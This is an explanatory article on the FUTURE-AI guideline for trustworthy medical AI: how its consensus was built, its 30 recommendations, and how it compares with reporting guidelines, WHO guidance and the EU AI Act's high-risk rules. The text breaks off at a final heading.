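# Karim Lekadir's FUTURE-AI guideline: its reception and its relation to other medical AI frameworks

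## What FUTURE-AI asks for and how its authors presented it

FUTURE-AI is a guideline for designing, testing and using trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare. It has 30 recommendations, most of them grouped under six principles whose initials spell the name: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) published it as *FUTURE-AI* in the BMJ, a British medical journal, on behalf of a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries. Karim Lekadir, who led the work, directs the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Lab at the University of Barcelona and has been a research professor of ICREA, a Catalan research institution, since 2024. According to the University of Barcelona's *Karim Lekadir* profile, he works on trustworthy and ethical AI for medicine, including methods for correcting bias and estimating a model's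 uncertainty.

Research on medical AI has grown much faster than its use on patients, and the team started from that gap. In *FUTURE-AI*, an undated talk to the International Telecommunication Union's focus group on AI for health, Lekadir counted 8,551 biomedical AI papers in the PubMed index for 2016 and 44,027 for 2021. The same slides give 210 as the number of AI tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals do not necessarily use cleared tools, and Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021), in *FUTURE-AI*, cited a survey from Australia and New Zealand in which most radiologists expected AI to improve their field, but over 80% of respondents had not used it in their daily practice.

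In 2025 Lekadir and colleagues said again, without new figures, that uptake was slow, and attributed this largely to a lack of trust. AI tools can make errors that harm patients, work worse for some groups than for others, be hard to inspect and expose private data. The team saw no widely accepted guideline for building tools that avoid these problems, since reporting guidelines cover what a study must disclose and the World Health Organization had written its guidance mainly for ministries and government agencies.

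### Three versions

Sixteen authors from five EU-funded projects on cancer and medical imaging wrote the 2021 paper, which covered only imaging. It already had the six principles, with 55 checklist items under them. Each item was phrased as one or more questions and tied to some of seven project stages, from the first clinical idea to monitoring after deployment. Many were quite technical. One question was whether developers had used phantoms (test objects scanned in place of a patient) to make images from different machines comparable, and another was whether the AI's explanations stayed the same after small changes to the input image.

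By September 2023 the scope had widened to healthcare as a whole and the list had shrunk. The preprint *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) listed 28 practices and credited 118 experts from 51 countries. The BMJ version has 30 recommendations and credits 117 experts from 50 countries. The team added one recommendation by splitting the preprint's single traceability item on human oversight and governance, moving oversight to a new item under usability. The other addition, General 3, is a recommendation that developers act on the risks they have identified.

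In his talk, which evidently predates the preprint, Lekadir had already presented "30 rules", but they differed from the 30 in the BMJ version. For example, the talk had separate rules for correcting bias, improving generalisation and improving robustness, while the BMJ version puts such corrections mostly under General 3.

### How the consortium reached agreement

The team used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment over several rounds and the organisers revise the text after each one. The process took 24 months and, by Lekadir and colleagues' count, eight rounds.

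Six working groups, each with three experts from the five European projects, took one principle each and proposed six to ten practices for it. After they removed overlaps, 55 draft recommendations remained. In the second round the consortium grew to 72 members, who rated every draft on a five-point scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". Drafts with more than 90% agreement went forward, and the organisers merged some and discarded others, in particular those that prescribed specific methods. That left 22 recommendations and a list of 16 contentious points. Members also asked for a seventh, "general" group for matters that cut across the principles, such as privacy and regulation. With six new items in that group, the third round brought the total to 30.

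Much of the later work was on wording. One draft said training data had to be "diverse, heterogeneous", and the next changed this to "representative" because many experts found "heterogeneous" ambiguous. In the sixth round, the organisers invited 44 new experts to bring in more patient advocates, social scientists and regulatory specialists, and more people from Africa, Latin America and Asia. When these experts did not agree on a recommendation, it was usually because they had misread it or found it unclear.

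The experts discussed the remaining issues in four online meetings in June 2023. One dispute was over whether developers should systematically test tools against adversarial attacks, which are inputs manipulated to fool the model. The group classified this as a cybersecurity issue. Another was over a proposal to have third parties carry out clinical evaluations, which the experts dropped because they judged it impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. In the final vote, each recommendation drew less than 5% disagreement, mostly over how strongly to recommend it rather than whether to include it.

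The preprint reports that the June 2023 meetings ended with 28 recommendations, whereas the BMJ paper reports that they settled the final 30. The organisers sought out patient advocates, among other groups, in round six, but the authors state that direct involvement of patients and the public was not feasible because they lacked dedicated funding.

### Six principles, two levels

According to Lekadir's slides, the name FUTURE began with five terms from a literature review, with the initials F, E, U, R and T. A sixth term, universality, was then added, and the six were reordered to spell FUTURE. In the BMJ paper, universality covers generalisability, adaptability and interoperability.

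Each recommendation has two grades, one for research tools and one for deployable tools, and each grade is either "recommended" or "highly recommended". Research tools are proofs of concept still in the experimental phase, while deployable tools are intended for use with patients. In 2023, Lekadir and colleagues separated the two using a nine-step scale of technological readiness, on which steps 1 to 4 counted as research. The table summarises the principles, with counts from the BMJ paper's list.

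| Group | What it means | Recommendations | Highly recommended for research tools | Highly recommended for deployable tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equal performance across individuals and groups, including disadvantaged ones | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Universality | The tool works beyond the setting where its developers built it | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Traceability | Documentation and monitoring of the tool from development to use | 6 | 1 | 6 |
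| Usability | End users can reach a clinical goal with it efficiently and safely | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Robustness | Accuracy holds when the input data vary | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explainability | Clinically meaningful information about the logic behind a result | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| General | Stakeholders, privacy, risk measures, evaluation plan, regulation, ethics, social effects | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | | 30 | 13 | 26 |

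The definitions are less absolute than they look in a table. FUTURE-AI accepts that perfect fairness may be impossible, and asks developers to identify, report and minimise bias. Under Explainability 1, developers should first find out from users whether the tool needs explanations.

Thirteen recommendations are graded one level higher for deployment than for research, and nine of those concern traceability or usability, such as audits, logs, training and tests with real users. A research team can therefore treat most of the measures for running a tool in a hospital as advisable, while the work on data and robustness is expected of it from the start. Four items are only "recommended" at both stages. One is Fairness 2, collecting information on patients' attributes, even though Fairness 3, the check for bias, requires that information. The authors accordingly qualify Fairness 3 with "when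 possible".

### One tool through the lifecycle

For use in practice, the team arranged the 30 items in four phases: ten in design, five in development, eight in evaluation and seven in deployment. The items come with tables of examples from many areas of medicine. A hypothetical tool that looks for cancer on breast MRI scans can show how the items fit together.

In the design phase, developers begin by bringing in patients, radiologists, ethicists and data managers (General 1), perhaps at a one-day workshop, such as the 15-person one given as an example. Together they decide what the tool is for, who will use it (Usability 1) and in what kind of clinic, since a model for scanners above 1.5 tesla may not work at a hospital with a 0.5 tesla machine (Universality 1). They list what could make scans differ, such as the scanner's manufacturer or a patient moving during the scan (Robustness 1),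 and what could make the tool work worse for some women than for others, such as age or ethnicity (Fairness 1). Lekadir and colleagues' favourite example is breast density, because, as they explained in 2021, existing clinical registries generally contain too few women with dense breasts.

The need for explanations depends on the tool's task (Explainability 1). FUTURE-AI considers them unnecessary for outlining a structure on an image but critical for a diagnosis. The developers also label their data by a common standard, here BI-RADS, the usual scheme for reporting breast findings (Universality 2). They look into ethical problems specific to the application (General 6) and into social and environmental effects, such as radiologists losing skills (General 7). They also open a risk management file and keep it open for as long as the tool exists (Traceability 1).

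**Development.** The developers next collect scans that reflect the variations on the list (Robustness 2) and, subject to consent and ethical approval, record each woman's age, breast density and any implants (Fairness 2). They protect these data (General 2). They train a baseline model, look for its weaknesses and try to correct them, for instance by resampling the data so that dense breasts carry more weight (General 3). They also build the interface that lets a radiologist check and overrule a result (Usability 2).

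**Evaluation.** A plan specifies the test data, the metrics and the standard of comparison, which here could be a radiologist's reading of the same scans (General 4). The developers test the tool on outside data, such as the public breast cancer dataset MAMA-MIA, and at more than one hospital (Universality 3). One of the authors' example measures of bias is the statistical parity difference, which is the share of patients the tool flags in one group minus the share it flags in another. A value between −0.1 and 0.1 counts as fair. If the tool needs a correction, the developers measure how much the correction reduces accuracy and report any bias that remains (Fairness 3).

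They compare how long radiologists take with and without the tool (Usability 4) and test whether it benefits patients and is safe for them, possibly in a randomised trial (Usability 5). They blur scans or add noise to see whether the results hold (Robustness 3), and check that the explanations make sense to clinicians without making them overconfident (Explainability 2). They record the findings in the documentation, which ranges from a leaflet for patients and professionals to a technical file (Traceability 2).

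**Deployment.** A hospital that adopts the tool needs evidence from its own patients and workflow, and if performance drops there, the developers recalibrate the model (Universality 4). They also train the staff (Usability 3) and install checks that catch faulty scans and implausible results (Traceability 3). Logs record what users did and decided (Traceability 5), and an internal team or outside company audits the tool on a schedule, such as once a year (Traceability 4). The parties decide who is in charge of this work and who answers for errors (Traceability 6). Compliance with the applicable regulations (General 5) also falls in this phase, though the authors advise identifying the rules early.

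### The authors' case that the guideline is practical

The team based FUTURE-AI's format on the FAIR principles for managing research data, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In his talk, Lekadir listed FAIR's strengths. It is compact, with four principles and 15 items, and experts had "sort of" agreed on it internationally. It also complements data protection law and has the backing of authorities, and an EU funding call for clinical AI required applicants to comply with it. He wanted FUTURE-AI to be "compact as FAIR" and to stick to general rules. He contrasted this with ALTAI, a self-assessment list from an EU expert group that has about 140 questions and applies to AI of every kind.

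To help developers apply its general rules, FUTURE-AI includes tables, organized around the lifecycle, that break every recommendation into steps with examples. Traceability 1, on risk management, has nine steps, including rating each risk from "very likely" to "rare" and reviewing the risks periodically, for example every six months. Lekadir and colleagues call the result "easy-to-use, step-by-step guidance". The techniques in the tables are suggestions. To protect patients' data, a team might remove identifying details, encrypt the data, or use federated learning, which trains a model across several hospitals without pooling their records. The authors leave the choice to the developers because the best method varies with the application. The project's website adds a self-assessment checklist of questions and examples. The authors also argue that following the guideline early could cost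 less than repairing a finished tool.

In FUTURE-AI, "risk informed" means that developers first work out what could go wrong with their particular tool and then choose measures to fit, weighing the side effects. For example, recording patients' ethnicity helps to reveal bias but makes patients easier to re-identify. "Assumption-free" means that developers should ask the people concerned about risks and needs rather than presume to know them in advance. In a research highlight for ICREA, Lekadir calls continuous engagement with these people a principal recommendation of the work and gives an example from another of his projects, on AI in obstetric care. His team asked groups of pregnant women in rural Kenya about their needs, hopes and worries, and learned that involving local religious leaders in designing and promoting the tools could widen acceptance.

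The authors rely on the same thinking when they claim that one guideline can serve radiology, genomics and mobile health. They say that under the first recommendation for each principle, developers identify what is specific to their case, so the list can remain general.

The authors describe FUTURE-AI as a "living" framework, as they had in 2021. They concede that some recommendations have no clear standard behind them yet, and they invite comments through the website. Gary Collins, a professor of medical statistics at Oxford and one of the authors, emphasized this when his department, NDORMS, announced the publication. He said the guideline would "evolve over time" with new technologies and feedback, and that it would give clinicians, patients and health authorities the confidence to adopt AI tools. In the BMJ paper, the authors also promised more detailed work for single fields of medicine.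 For imaging, where the project began, *A Review of Methods for Trustworthy AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) has since gone through the recommendations and offered concrete metrics for meeting them.

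## How FUTURE-AI relates to TRIPOD+AI, CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and WHO guidance

Several checklists for medical AI research already existed when Karim Lekadir's consortium started work in 2021, and more appeared before the BMJ published the FUTURE-AI paper. Most were reporting guidelines, which cover only what published studies should disclose. They have no legal force, though journals can require them. TRIPOD+AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI are among the best known, and each applies to a different kind of study.

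### Three reporting guidelines

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies that build or test models for predicting how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. It is based on TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist from 2015, when most such models used conventional regression. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (2021) set out the plan for an AI version. Collins, Moons and colleagues published the finished checklist in April 2024 as *TRIPOD+AI statement*. It has 27 items and covers regression and machine learning.

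Authors who use TRIPOD+AI describe their data sources, patients and predictors, explain how they prepared the data, specify the model and report its performance. A weak study can still meet all these requirements. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, warn against treating TRIPOD+AI as a mark of methodological quality, since it concerns only transparency.

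CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI tool or usual care. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the 37 in the general CONSORT checklist for trials. They put 29 candidate items to 103 people in a two-stage Delphi survey, settled the list at a two-day meeting of 31 people and piloted it with 34. Trial authors must state, among other things, which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor-quality input data and how the tool's output affected decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the tool's errors, or justify not doing one.

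DECIDE-AI covers the stage before a large trial, when clinicians first use a tool on a small scale with real patients. A tool that reads stored scans well may still fail in a clinic if radiologists distrust it or it slows them down. Vasey and colleagues published the guideline in May 2022, after a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022), a review of such frameworks, DECIDE-AI focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Authors who follow it report details such as how they trained users, how often users agreed with the tool and why users departed from its advice.

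| Guideline | Published | Stage covered | Items | What it commits a team to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | April 2024 | Building and testing a prediction model | 27 | Disclosing the data, the model and its performance |
| DECIDE-AI | May 2022 | First small-scale use with real patients | 27, of which 17 are specific to AI | Disclosing how the tool and its users performed, including errors and harm |
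| CONSORT-AI | September 2020 | Randomised trials | 14, on top of 37 general ones | Disclosing how the tool worked within the trial |
| FUTURE-AI | February 2025 | Design to monitoring after deployment | 30 | Doing the work that makes a tool trustworthy, and documenting it |

### Reporting a bias and reducing it

Suppose the hypothetical breast MRI tool finds 90% of cancers in most women but only 75% in women with dense breasts. Under DECIDE-AI, a team that had planned to compare these groups must report the difference in outcomes. It must also say whether it used any method to make the algorithm fairer, but it could answer "no", leave the gap as it was and still comply.

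Under FUTURE-AI, the same team should have looked for such a gap from the start, tested a remedy and reported any remaining difference. Both guidelines lead to disclosure, but FUTURE-AI recommends trying to fix the gap first. This recommendation is not very strict, since it has only the lower of the two grades for research tools, and FUTURE-AI sets no general limit beyond which a biased tool should stay out of clinics.

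The two kinds of guideline complement each other. In Traceability 2, the recommendation on documentation, Lekadir and colleagues suggest that a team publish its results according to an AI reporting guideline. They give "TRIPOD-AI" as their example but cite its 2021 protocol, even though their introduction cites the finished TRIPOD+AI. A developer who looked up the reference would find a plan for the checklist instead of the checklist. The slip is small but awkward, because they promise step-by-step guidance.

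Gary Collins, the first author of TRIPOD+AI, is also an author of FUTURE-AI, as are his co-authors Ben Glocker and Lena Maier-Hein. Marzyeh Ghassemi, another TRIPOD+AI author, belongs to the FUTURE-AI consortium, as does An-Wen Chan, who co-wrote SPIRIT-AI, the companion to CONSORT-AI for trial protocols. This overlap may help explain why FUTURE-AI leaves reporting to the existing checklists. It also means Collins's praise for FUTURE-AI should not count as an outside endorsement from the reporting-guideline field.

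### How well authors follow the reporting guidelines

Researchers have had time to score published papers against CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, examined 65 randomised trials of AI. The median trial met 90% of the items, but only ten trials reported using CONSORT-AI, and 41 named no reporting guideline. Those 41 still had a median score of 84%, against 96% for the ten. Authors can evidently meet most of a checklist without relying on it, partly because 37 of the 51 items are established rules for any trial, so a high score is weak evidence of a guideline's influence.

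Despite the high median, many trials also omitted important details. Only 20% met the item on the algorithm's version, so a hospital reading one of the others could not be sure that the product on offer was the one the researchers had tested. Only 42% met the item on whether and how others could get access to the tool or its code. Of the 52 journals that published these trials, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. Several of the scorers, including Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, had also written CONSORT-AI.

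Compliance with DECIDE-AI was much lower in a study of 19 papers on AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, found that the papers met 84.7% of the generic items, such as stating the study's objectives, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None cited DECIDE-AI, though ten could not have been expected to, because nine came out before the guideline and one in the same month. But the nine later papers did hardly any better, averaging 8.4 out of 28 points for the AI-specific items on the review's own scores, compared with 8.2 for the nine earlier ones.

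The selection of papers probably also lowered the scores. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues treated patients' informed consent as the sign of an early clinical evaluation, so their sample includes papers that mainly compare algorithms. Expecting these papers to report clinicians' learning curves makes little sense.

The most recent evidence comes from *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, in which Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 trial reports, nearly all on large language models, against CONSORT-AI's 14 AI-specific items. Nine of the reports cited CONSORT-AI. Adherence to individual items ranged from zero to 98.6%. No report fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality input, and 23% stated the algorithm's version.

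These percentages do not show that reporting has declined since the earlier review. Ko and colleagues gave credit for an item only if a report answered every applicable question they had derived from it. For the version item, one question was whether the version had changed during the trial. The checklist is also part of the problem. It was designed for conventional AI, where it is natural, for example, to set a minimum image resolution for the input. It has no item for the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a language model) or for the settings that control how the model generates its answers, although other researchers would need both to repeat a trial.

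FUTURE-AI's recommendations are more general and may stay useful longer, but Lekadir and colleagues mention chat assistants only in passing, and their tables contain few examples that a team building one could copy. Compliance with FUTURE-AI is also harder to check. Anyone can score a published trial against CONSORT-AI, and an editor can ask for a missing item, but much of the work that FUTURE-AI recommends happens inside a company or hospital, where outsiders may never see it.

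### WHO's three documents

The World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance overlaps with FUTURE-AI more than the BMJ paper suggests. WHO's 2021 report, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, sets out six principles: autonomy, safety and well-being, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) groups WHO's guidance with FUTURE-AI as overarching frameworks, broader in scope than the reporting of single studies.

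WHO's six principles overlap in part with FUTURE-AI's six. WHO's equity corresponds to FUTURE-AI's fairness, and its transparency and accountability correspond to explainability and traceability. Autonomy is not one of FUTURE-AI's principles, although its recommendations on human oversight and ethical issues touch on it. Robustness has no direct counterpart among WHO's principles, which is understandable in a document about ethics.

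Lekadir and colleagues argued that, because WHO meant the report for governments, it "did not explore the technical and clinical aspects of trustworthy AI". Much of the report is about what governments should do, but an annex gives considerations for AI developers, so the criticism is only partly fair. *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research* took 11 items from that annex, grouped them under design, development and deployment, and used them to judge eight reporting guidelines. The first three items are to clarify the objectives, to engage stakeholders and understand contexts, and to define ethical issues through consultation. All three have close equivalents in FUTURE-AI's design phase.

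The description is even less accurate for WHO's later work. In October 2023, WHO published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*. It is written mainly for regulators, but FUTURE-AI makes recommendations on all six of its areas: documentation, risk management across a product's lifecycle, clinical validation, data quality, privacy, and collaboration among the parties involved. The BMJ paper appeared 16 months later, yet its passage on WHO cites only the 2021 report.

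WHO's third document, from 2024, covers large multimodal models, which can work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. It has more than 40 recommendations and, according to Elnaeem, warns that such models can produce false statements and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. FUTURE-AI also says to assess automation bias in tests with users, but has no recommendation specific to invented text. WHO calls for mandatory audits of widely used models after release, whereas FUTURE-AI leaves the parties running a tool to schedule audits and appoint the auditor.

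By 2025, WHO had dealt with technical and clinical matters. FUTURE-AI's advantage over WHO's documents is its format, which gives a development team one graded list to work through, with examples for each step. This format is a better argument for the guideline than the one in the BMJ paper.

### Was it the first of its kind?

Lekadir and colleagues call FUTURE-AI the "first structured and holistic guideline" for trustworthy healthcare AI based on agreement among a wide range of international experts and covering a tool from design to monitoring. Each part of that description distinguishes it from at least one other framework. TRIPOD+AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI, which are reporting guidelines, also came out of large international consensus processes, but none of them covers a tool's whole life cycle. WHO's annex covers design through deployment, but offers only broad considerations.

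The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, comes closer. It released a blueprint for trustworthy health AI in April 2023, before the FUTURE-AI preprint. In June 2024 it released a draft guide for public comment, which covered the lifecycle from planning to monitoring for developers and hospitals. Both documents predate the BMJ paper, but the coalition is largely American, so its guidance does not qualify as international.

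Another competitor is a set of recommendations that Labkoff and colleagues published in 2024. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work began with four webinars and a two-day workshop for more than 200 people, including clinicians, lawyers, software developers and patients. Labkoff and colleagues then revised the text for four months until they agreed. The recommendations cover the stages from development and validation to certification and monitoring, but only for AI that supports clinical decisions.

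FUTURE-AI's claim to be first is therefore defensible if one dates the guideline from its 2023 preprint and keeps all the claim's qualifications. By February 2025, it was one of several lifecycle guides, though probably the one developed by the broadest international group.

López Medina and colleagues searched six databases for literature up to February 2026 and described 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI. They do not include FUTURE-AI, which a leading journal had published a year earlier, or the Coalition for Health AI's guide. The search may have missed FUTURE-AI because of its wording, since the example given for PubMed required a term related to decision support, prediction or diagnosis, and FUTURE-AI's abstract has none. The omission is unlikely to reflect a judgement on quality, because the 46 include a simulation study of sample sizes and a manual on writing prompts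 for public health.

The review helps to compare FUTURE-AI with other frameworks, although its counts are approximate (at one point the reviewers report five frameworks but name six). Of the 44 frameworks they assessed for validation, 39 were meant for research and only four for judging clinical usefulness. When they compared the frameworks with UNESCO's ethical principles for AI, human oversight scored lowest, at 24.4%. No framework met all their criteria on validation and performance. FUTURE-AI addresses several of these gaps, at least on paper, with recommendations on human oversight, clinical utility and testing with outside data.

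Only two of the 46 frameworks had undergone empirical validation, such as a check that different people using the same framework reach similar scores. The BMJ paper on FUTURE-AI likewise reports no test of whether teams that follow the guideline build better AI tools.

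## How FUTURE-AI fits the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk medical AI

Unlike FUTURE-AI, WHO's guidance and reporting guidelines, the EU AI Act is legally binding. It has been in force since August 2024, and its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. Much medical AI is high-risk under the Act, but some is not. However, Lekadir and colleagues state in General 5, the recommendation on regulation, that the Act "classifies all AI tools in healthcare as high risk" and that all of them must therefore undergo conformity assessments.

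### When medical AI is high-risk

A tool can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies if the AI is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. In medicine, the relevant laws are two 2017 regulations, one on medical devices and the other on in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood.

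Both regulations sort devices into four classes by risk. Makers can assess most devices in the lowest class themselves, but the higher classes require a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. Under the medical device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in the second-lowest class or above. The hypothetical breast MRI tool informs a diagnosis, so it is high-risk.

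In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component does not count if it only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An AI help function in an MRI scanner's menu would therefore normally not count. The change does not affect the breast MRI tool, which is a medical device in its own right.

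AI can also count as high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III. In healthcare, these include deciding for a public authority who is eligible for services, assessing risks and setting prices in health insurance, and triaging emergency calls or emergency patients. A company that makes AI for pricing health insurance, for example, checks its own compliance, because the Act provides for outside assessors, called notified bodies, only for the biometric systems on the list.

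Some AI tools in healthcare are not high-risk under the Act. One example is a tool that predicts which patients will miss their MRI appointments so that the hospital can send reminders. It has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device, and Annex III does not list this use.

The BMJ paper's statement is therefore wrong, though the same simplification is common elsewhere. The title of a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, also lacks a qualification. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, is more precise and refers to "most" AI-enabled devices. A developer who believed the BMJ sentence might pay for an assessment that isn't required, which is safer than skipping a necessary one. The paper's step-by-step tables also include advice to consult regulatory experts, who should catch the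 error.

### What is law in December 2026 and what is only proposed

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The original Act set them to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

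Some other parts of the Act already apply, including Article 4, on AI literacy. It requires companies and hospitals to take measures to help their staff understand the AI they work with. The July amendments softened this duty, and employers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. FUTURE-AI's Usability 3, on training users, largely overlaps with Article 4.

The AI Act also continues to apply directly to medical devices, which was in doubt for several months. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Companies whose products fall under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements alongside the product law. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, whose makers must meet those requirements only if lawmakers write them into the product law. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament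 and of the Council* (2025) set out a revision of the two device regulations. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, it would also move both regulations to Section B.

The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority in March 2026, Medical Device Network reported. But the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep devices under both sets of rules. Its position prevailed in the deal of May 2026, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. Only the machinery law moved from Section A to Section B.

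The Commission's proposal is still pending because the revision of the device regulations is a separate bill. In June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded that several governments supported limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the bill on 3 December, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. In June, the full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. It must then agree on a text with the Council, and devices stay in Section A until it does.

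Testing organisations disagree about how much the move would matter. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects developers to face the same requirements as before, because these would reappear in the device regulations. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing, but the worry is reasonable. According to Gleiss Lutz, the proposal would require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules for devices. For machinery, lawmakers went further and ordered the Commission to adopt such rules, with a consistent level of protection, in time for August 2028.

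The bill could also change which medical AI counts as high-risk. It would make the involvement of notified bodies more proportionate to a device's risk. If some devices stopped needing assessment by a notified body, their AI would no longer meet the test in Article 6(1), even if the device regulations stayed in Section A.

A smaller reduction in duties is already law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the Act's overlapping requirements. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work. A device maker's exact duties in 2028 are therefore not settled.

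### Matching the duties to the recommendations

The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems closely match FUTURE-AI's recommendations. The matches below come from comparing the two texts and have no official status.

| Duty under the Act | Closest recommendations | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Traceability 1 | The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable; FUTURE-AI sets no such condition |
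| Data governance (Article 10) | Fairness 1 to 3, Robustness 2 | FUTURE-AI suggests particular measures of bias; the Act names none |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Traceability 2 | The Act has a list of minimum contents |
| Logs (Article 12) | Traceability 5 | FUTURE-AI's logs also cover clinicians' decisions |
| Information for users (Article 13) | Traceability 2, Usability 3 | The Act requires instructions for the organisation using the tool; FUTURE-AI adds a leaflet for the public |
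| Human oversight (Article 14) | Usability 2 | The Act requires a way to stop the system; FUTURE-AI mentions shutdown only as one possible safeguard |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Robustness 3, General 2 | Under the Act, the instructions must state the tool's accuracy |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Traceability 3 and 4 | The Act makes the provider responsible; FUTURE-AI lets the parties assign the work |

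A team that followed all of these recommendations for the breast MRI tool would have much of the material for its technical file, including a list of risks, a description of the training scans, results for women with dense breasts and a plan for audits. Article 15 also treats adversarial attacks as a cybersecurity matter, as FUTURE-AI does.

FUTURE-AI comes closest to conflicting with EU rules over patients' personal attributes. EU data protection law gives special protection to some of the attributes that Fairness 2 covers, such as ethnicity and medical conditions. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the Act in July, allows developers to process such data to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. Developers may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it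 once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

A team that relied on Article 4a instead of patients' consent could have trouble with Traceability 4, because an annual audit for new biases requires the same attributes again, and an outside auditor could not see them.

The grades also don't always match the Act's requirements. For deployable tools, Fairness 2, on collecting information about patients, is the only recommendation in the table without the higher grade. But Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for bias, which they can hardly do without that information. Many of the other recommendations have the lower grade for research tools, which fits the Act's exemption for systems developed solely for scientific research. However, if a company later turns the prototype into a product, it must document where the training data came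 from and how the team selected them. This may be impossible to reconstruct years later, so a research group that hopes to sell its tool would do well to treat the lower-graded recommendations as if they had the higher grade.

### What only one of them covers

The Act assigns each duty to a particular party. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, such as a hospital. Lekadir and colleagues instead make the whole development team jointly responsible for following the recommendations, with roles that vary by project.

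Providers must also run a quality management system, with written procedures for activities such as design, testing, data handling and contact with authorities. FUTURE-AI makes recommendations on many of these activities but not on a system for managing them together. Medical device makers already need such a system and can add the AI procedures to it.

Notified bodies check whether a medical device meets the AI Act's requirements as part of its ordinary conformity assessment, and Team-NB emphasises that this remains a single procedure. Bodies approved under the device regulations may do this work for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. FUTURE-AI has no comparable third-party check, as its checklist is for self-assessment.

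A provider that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the July amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms.

FUTURE-AI goes further than the Act on clinical use. The Act requires data suited to the setting where the provider intends the tool to be used, but it does not require a separate test at every hospital, as Universality 4 recommends.

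The AI Act also has no equivalent of Usability 5's test of clinical benefit, which can include savings for the hospital. A breast MRI tool could be accurate, robust and well documented without benefiting patients. The device regulations fill part of this gap by requiring clinical evidence that a device is safe, performs as intended and has benefits that outweigh its risks. Manufacturers do not have to show that it saves a hospital time or money.

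FUTURE-AI also goes beyond the Act in Explainability 2, which recommends testing explanations with users. The Act requires providers to give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output, but it doesn't require them to check whether, for example, a heatmap over a scan makes radiologists trust a wrong result. Such studies take time and need willing clinicians, and FUTURE-AI gives the recommendation the lower of its two grades.

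### No presumption of conformity

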